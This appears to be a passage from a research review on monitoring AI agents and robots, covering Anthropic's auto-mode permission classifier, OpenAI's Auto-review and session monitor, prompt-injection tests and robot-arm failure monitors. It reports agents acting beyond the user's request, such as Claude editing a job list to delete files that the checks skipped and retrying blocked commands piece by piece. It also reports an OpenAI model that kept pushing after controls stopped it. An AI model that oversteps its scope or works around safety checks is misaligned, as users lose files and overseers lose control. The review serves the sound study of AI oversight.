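### An independent test with an FNR of 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests whose limits were easy to overstep. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Fixed rules determined which jobs this covered, and the system also contained very similar jobs with the wrong ticket, owner or environment.

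Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and more than half of them affected something outside the request.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Of these, blocked | FNR | Authorised | Of these, blocked | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 27 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 0 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |

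The exempt edits arose because the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list instead, and auto mode does not check such edits. Many companies keep these lists in a separate cloud service, so editing a local file would delete nothing. Projects whose files control live systems do have this problem, but it is probably less common in practice than in the test.

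File edits make up 44% of the misses but explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% FNR. Without them, the FNR falls from 81% to 70%, which closes 11 points of the 64-point gap. The choice of tasks explains more. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and without it the overall FNR is 64%. In the remaining tasks, permitted and forbidden targets still looked almost alike, and the information that separated them was often in tool outputs that the classifier doesn't read. Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their figures directly with Anthropic's, which come from accidents in ordinary work.

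Still, the tasks were close to what Anthropic designed auto mode for. According to its March article, the classifier would block Claude from guessing which branches or job the user meant after requests such as "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job". In the test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs. The test therefore reveals a weakness in judging the scope of vague requests, even though 81% is not a realistic estimate for everyday use.

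Service restarts accounted for 13 of the 22 false blocks behind the 19.8% false positive rate. In these cases, Claude often retried a blocked command piece by piece, adding another false block each time. The classifier was also stricter in production environments, where it wrongly blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, compared with 9.2% in test environments.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier notices commands with many targets more readily than precise but unauthorised ones. The false-negative rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest requests. This evidence is weak because the two confidence intervals overlap, although the paper states that they do not, and because the mix of tasks differed between the groups.

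Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran each request once, with one model, and used another Claude model to label the actions. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Changing the six disputed labels would have moved the false negative rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

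### Harm that does not appear in the command

The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what it deletes and might include the source code. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge a command's real effects. The classifier can do this if Claude wrote the Makefile during the session, because the text then appears in a tool call. If the Makefile was already there, the classifier has only the harmless-looking command to go by.

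Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested the design of auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% for an agent without any approval step. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. These results reflect auto mode's design more than the performance of Anthropic's classifier, because the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent. The agent without approval also ran in different software, which may account for some of the differences.

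Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. It then gives a short report of the changes to a model that decides whether to keep them. If the model doesn't approve, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. When they replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper and kept everything else the same, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set.

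For each hidden task, Wu and colleagues also made a harmless twin with the same request and command. An approving model that read the whole conversation wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins without a report and 1.0% with one. A stricter classifier would not have solved the problem, because the missing information was in the code. Caper is limited because it can't undo a message that has left the computer, and because a tool might behave differently on a second run.

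### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. In Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the agent works freely inside the sandbox, and a second agent reviews an action only when Codex asks to cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After the denials, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

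The table compares the two systems, using the developers' own tests and the documentation in OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions without review | reading, edits inside the project, commands that the user's rules allow | everything that the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer reads | user's messages and tool calls | these, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
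| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed actions |

The error rates are not directly comparable. Synthetic cases may be easier than real ones, as they were for Anthropic's classifier. The 0.9% is the share of user-approved actions that were denied, and since users approve nearly everything, some of these denials may have been correct. Denials make up only 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox.

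In auto mode, 20 false blocks will interrupt a session, even if they are days apart. Auto-review counts a denial toward its limit only if it occurred in the current turn and within the last 50 reviews. After a denial, a user can also approve that exact action. The reviewer then checks it again, taking the approval into account, and may still refuse.

A sandbox greatly reduces the number of decisions, but the reviewer never examines what happens inside it. According to Wu and colleagues, most of the harm in their tests would not have reached Auto-review under its default settings, because the files were inside the agent's workspace.

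The companies also treat tool outputs differently. Anthropic's classifier does not receive them in full. Anthropic found that including them, together with Claude's messages, made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer receives them and can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. This access should help with a request like "cancel my stale job", where a list of owners would show which job is the user's, but it also exposes the reviewer to any misleading text in the list. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by giving its classifier selected facts, such as whether a repository has unsaved changes.

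Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two systems. The test made ten attempts to redirect the agent with outside text in each of 72 situations. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is little evidence of how the two reviewers compare, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without permission checks, which left auto mode almost nothing to block. Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is much clearer evidence that a reviewer can help. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may be out of date.

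Determined attackers have got past both companies' classifiers in tests. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

### Judging a whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept trying after controls had stopped it, and some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an unauthorised result. OpenAI paused access to the model.

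OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, looking for signs that the model is getting round a user's instruction or a safety limit. The formal monitors described earlier also use the history of a run, but someone has to write down the forbidden order of events for them. OpenAI's monitor has to recognise what a sequence is leading to without such a rule. When it raises a flag, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the actions and decides whether the model may continue.

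To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It does not give error rates. The model also did not necessarily attempt the same thing each time, so the safeguards may not be the reason a run had no violation. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

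A false alarm that pauses a session after hours of work is more disruptive than one that refuses a single command. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The user also makes the final decision on whether the model continues. Users who see such an alert once a week may read it more carefully than the testers read their fiftieth permission prompt. However, OpenAI has not published how often users let the model continue, or how often they were right to do so.

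## Robot-arm monitors and the cost of acting on a flag

A correct flag is worth acting on only if the response leads to a better outcome than carrying on. Suppose a monitor correctly predicts that a robot arm will fail to put a bowl on a plate. If the failure would just waste time, and the only possible response is to stop, put everything back and start again, it may be better to let the attempt finish.

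*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out when acting on a monitor's flag is worthwhile. The monitors it tests predict task failures by a robot, not rule violations. The same reasoning applies to constraint violations only where someone can state the costs of a violation, a correction and a false alarm in a common unit.

### Restoring the robot to an earlier moment

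In an ordinary run, nobody can observe what a different response would have achieved, which is why the Air Force and Lockheed Martin could disagree about the number of aircraft saved. In a simulator, researchers can go back and try. RESCUE saves the complete state of the robot and its control software every 8 or 10 steps. It later restores the saved states and runs each one forward several times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, under two responses:

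- Continue: the policy, which is the model that controls the arm, carries on as before.
- Recover: the arm pauses, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and pulls back. The policy then tries again. This fixed script takes 20 or 30 steps.

The researchers calculate the cost of a third response, stopping and starting again, from the lengths of the recorded runs.

The experiments used two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The data consist of 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 branches run from restored states. An episode counts as a failure if the robot hasn't finished the task after 220 steps.

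The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state from which some available response has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining time. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a state with two successes in four restarts does not qualify.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that adds disturbances to standard tasks. Only 14 of these failures had a saved state from which continuing would probably have worked. When recovery was also available, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither continuing nor recovery was good enough from any saved state.

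The recovery script did not always work better than letting the robot continue. With π0.5, continuing alone and the script alone could each rescue 25 of 55 failures. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, continuing could rescue 50 of 51 failures in one set, while the script could rescue only 43.

The F-16's collision avoidance system can wait until the last moment because it calculates when its recovery maneuver will stop working. A robot arm's monitor doesn't make this calculation, and the horizon, the last point at which a response can still work, often passes before anything looks wrong. For OpenVLA-OFT, in cases where the arm dropped an object and continuing was the only response, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop.

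### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even when an attempt is certain to fail, stopping it early may save very little. The calculation uses one reset as its unit of cost and these quantities:

- p is the share of attempts that fail if nobody intervenes.
- d is the share of those failures that the monitor flags.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of otherwise successful attempts that it flags.
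- c is the cost of one step, measured in resets.
- T_f is the average length of the failed attempts that the monitor flags, and t_d is the average step at which it flags them.
- T_s is the average length that the wrongly flagged attempts would have had, and t_fa is the average step at which the monitor flags them.
- C is the expected cost of completing the task, including all repeated attempts, if nobody intervenes.

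Without a monitor, a failed attempt runs to its end, and then the robot needs a reset and a new attempt. If L is the average length of a successful attempt and failed attempts all have length T_f, then

C = (1 − p)cL + p(cT_f + 1 + C)

Stopping on a flag changes this cost in two ways. On a real failure, the reset and the new attempt are necessary anyway, so the flag saves only the remaining steps, c(T_f − t_d). On an attempt that would have succeeded, the flag adds a reset and a new attempt but saves the steps that were left, so it costs 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa). At break-even, the expected costs with and without the monitor are equal, so a new attempt costs C in both cases and the savings must equal the extra costs:

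p × d × c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p × d × c(T_f − t_d) / {(1 − p) × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]}

For example, suppose a reset counts as much as 1,000 steps, so c is 0.001. Successful attempts take 100 steps, failed ones take 200, and 10% of attempts fail. Then C = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 1 + C), so C is about 0.233. The monitor flags 80% of failures at step 100 and raises its false flags at step 50.

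In 1,000 attempts, the monitor correctly stops 80 failures and saves 100 steps each time, equivalent to 8 resets in total. Each false flag wastes 1 + 0.233 − 0.05, or about 1.18, resets. The monitor yields a net saving only if it raises fewer than seven false flags among the 900 successful attempts, which puts the break-even rate at 0.75%. An ideal detector that flagged every failure at step 0 would save 20 resets and break even at 1.9%.

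### Good detectors that cost more than they save

The table shows the formula applied to a simple monitor that raises a flag when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. The researchers set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate was higher on new data.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures that the monitor flags | 87.9% | 51.9% |
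| Average step of these flags, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| FPR that an ideal detector could afford | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| FPR that this monitor could afford | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Its actual FPR | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, stopping on every flag raised the cost of a completed task by 0.0835 resets, or 28%. The figures imply a precision of about 66%, far higher than that of many monitors in earlier sections. But a correct flag saves only 0.09 resets and a false one adds 1.24, so 93% of flags would have to be correct for stopping to break even. Elkan's cost threshold gives the same figure.

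A rule that used no sensors did better. It stopped every attempt still running at step 168 and was only 0.004 resets worse than never intervening, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared their cost measure with five standard measures of detection quality and timing, using 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set. The monitor passed in 61 of the 75 cases judged by a standard measure. It passed in none of the 15 judged by the cost measure, which required clear evidence that stopping on the flags had a lower cost than never intervening. The results overlap heavily because they reuse the same monitors and data, so 61 out of 75 is not a pass rate to expect elsewhere.

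The standard measures were so favourable partly because every failure in the data lasted the full 220 steps. A score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The gripper monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random failure above a random success, was 0.979 over whole episodes but 0.637 when the researchers used only an early part of each episode.

Responding to a flag with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. For both unweakened policies on LIBERO-Plus, however, intervening still did not clearly cost less than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, the best threshold produced no flags on new data in five of eight cases.

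### What the reset price and the simulator contribute

The researchers chose to count a reset as ten typical successful attempts, but the result for the gripper monitor doesn't depend much on this choice. Even if a reset counted as only two attempts, stopping on the monitor's flags would add 0.055 resets per task. By the formula, the monitor would break even only if a reset counted as about 0.8 of a successful attempt, which might be realistic for a robot that sorts loose parts and can pick up the next one.

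The assumption that failures do no damage matters far more. In the simulator, a failed attempt wastes at most 220 steps, and the robot can't break a glass, wear out a joint or hurt anyone. Suppose each failure also causes damage equivalent to D resets on average, and a flag comes early enough to prevent it. A correct flag then saves c(T_f − t_d) + D, and C rises as well. In the round-number example, if one failure in ten causes damage equivalent to ten resets, D is 1 and the break-even false positive rate rises from 0.75% to about 7.6%. For the gripper monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, preventable damage equivalent to only 0.6 resets per failure would justify its actual false positive rate of 7.25%.

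The low limit of 2.0–3.3% therefore applies only where failures do little harm and resets are burdensome. Using it for a robot that works next to people would be a mistake, because there is no agreed number of resets that equals an injury. It makes more sense to decide first how many dangerous events the monitor may miss, and then to reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows. The timing requirement also becomes stricter, because the robot must stop before it injures someone.

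The failure rate also matters. For a weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, one of the more sophisticated monitors slightly reduced costs in some tests, but not clearly enough to count among the 15 verdicts.

### Cheaper and better-chosen corrections

A false alarm does less harm if the correction takes little time or effort. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) attach a small failure predictor to a robot policy. When the predicted probability of failure is very high, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again. On a set of long simulated tasks, this reduced the failures of three policies by 19%, 30% and 48%.

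If F is the share of attempts that fail without intervention and S the share that succeed, and the intervention rescues a fraction r of the failures and spoils a fraction s of the successes, then the success rate changes by

rF − sS

The policy that failed most often had the largest gain in percentage points, from 61.0% to 68.4%. On an easier set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for each failure, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain.

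Landeg and Tambe's tests allowed twice the usual time limit, which leaves time for a retreat. They also chose the settings partly on the basis of the test runs. In the runs not used for this, the gain for π0.5 was 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the other two gains persisted. The results don't contradict RESCUE, which penalizes time and resets as well as counting successes.

The same trade-off affects language-model agents. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 to warn agents or undo their last action. Even the least harmful version cut one model's success rate on a question-answering test from 64.0% to 38.5%. Success rates improved only in a simulated household where the agents failed at least 84% of the time without help.

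A high predicted probability of failure isn't enough to tell whether a response will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored language-model agents to earlier states in the same household simulation and compared continuing, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Among states with a predicted failure probability above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. Correcting the probabilities can't separate these cases because it doesn't change how the states are ranked. They instead trained a controller on the results of the interventions. On 300 new tasks, it handed over less often than a controller based on failure scores (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

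*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does not use a flag. Its software predicts how far a robot's task will have progressed if the robot continues, looks from another angle or reaches for the object again, and picks the action with the most predicted progress. In five simulated tasks with hidden or slipping objects, success rose from 13.3% to 30.0%, while the best fixed repair strategy reached 21.7%. The robot has to move its camera before every decision, so the method takes time even when nothing is wrong.

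Other designers keep the flag but guarantee a limit on false alarms. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares what a robot's camera shows with what the planned movements should produce, and rewrites the rest of the plan when the difference is too large. It uses successful runs to set the threshold, so that at most a chosen share of similar successful runs, such as 5%, will have an unnecessary intervention. The guarantee covers only the first intervention in each run. It doesn't limit missed failures or ensure that the repaired plan is safe, and it may not hold if conditions change. In simulation, the whole system succeeded in 36.1% of tasks, compared with 27.6% for one that replanned at regular intervals about equally often. The flag accounts for 3.9 points of this 8.5-point gain, and the rest came from a better way of rewriting plans and a memory of earlier steps.

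### Barrier certificates and their monitors

A robot arm may also have a real constraint, such as staying inside a marked workspace. A barrier certificate is a mathematical argument that it will probably do so. The certificate is a function B that gives every state of the robot and its surroundings a danger score, with three properties:

- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
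- From any state inside the safe region, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current one.

If a robot's score doesn't rise on average, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most its starting score. For example, a robot that starts at 0.05 has to reach 1 to leave, and its score can grow twentyfold at most one time in 20.

For a complicated robot, engineers may train a neural network to produce the score. The network can be wrong in situations its training data did not cover, and a correct certificate can become invalid when a motor wears out. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test during each run whether the score really doesn't rise on average.

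Their monitor is a betting test like the one for fairness, but after each step it multiplies the evidence M by

1 + λ × (new score − old score)

The stake λ depends only on earlier steps. It is at least zero and at most 1 divided by the current score, so M can't become negative. If λ is 5 and the score rises from 0.10 to 0.14, M grows by 20%. As in the fairness test, the monitor raises a flag when M reaches 1/α, so the chance of a false alarm in any one episode is at most α. In a simulation with a provably valid certificate and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the highest false-alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%.

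The limit applies to false alarms about the certificate. A flag does not predict that the robot is about to leave the safe region, and the robot can leave without a flag because a valid certificate allows a small probability of leaving.

The guarantee delays the alarm. With α at 10%, M has to rise from 1 to 10, which takes 13 successive gains of 20%. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 episodes to 10%, an operator could set α at 0.1% for each episode, but M would then have to reach 1,000, which takes 38 such gains.

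The monitor can also use a threshold that changes during the episode. For an episode of at most K steps, the threshold at step t is

a^(K − t) / α

When a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, which filters out brief disturbances at the start. When a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, which allows earlier flags but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to α × a^(−(K − 1)).

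### Stopping a faulty robot arm

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, using three tasks and six faults. Some faults rotated the arm's movement commands, for instance by 180 degrees, and others pushed the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised a flag, the arm stopped and locked its joints. The table shows the results for 180 runs with a fault, each up to 300 steps long, with α set to 10%.

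| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per episode | Runs flagged | Runs that left the workspace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | – | 83 (46.1%) | 12 |
| Low at first | 27% | 137 | 19 (10.6%) | 10 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 (22.2%) | 10 |
| High at first | 10% | 63 | 65 (36.1%) | 12 |

The best safety result came from the threshold that starts low, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 27%. With the constant threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, about twice as many runs left the workspace. Under some faults the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before the monitor had collected enough evidence to raise a flag. The monitor raised no flags in 30 runs without a fault, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

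With the low initial threshold, 64 of the 137 stops prevented the arm from leaving the workspace. Most of the other 73 stopped an arm that would have stayed inside, though nearly all of those runs would have failed their tasks anyway. The exception was the weaker push, which never moved the arm out of the workspace. The monitor still stopped 15 of the 30 runs with that push, including two that would have completed the task. Whether the stops are worthwhile depends on how harmful an exit is and how rare such faults are, and the experiment specifies neither.

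Stopping the arm also doesn't get the bowl onto the plate. The researchers therefore used three extra runs with each fault to estimate how commands translated into movement, and used those estimates to correct the policy's commands. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. This repair was relatively easy because each fault stayed constant. For example, the software could cancel a fixed rotation by rotating the commands in the opposite direction.
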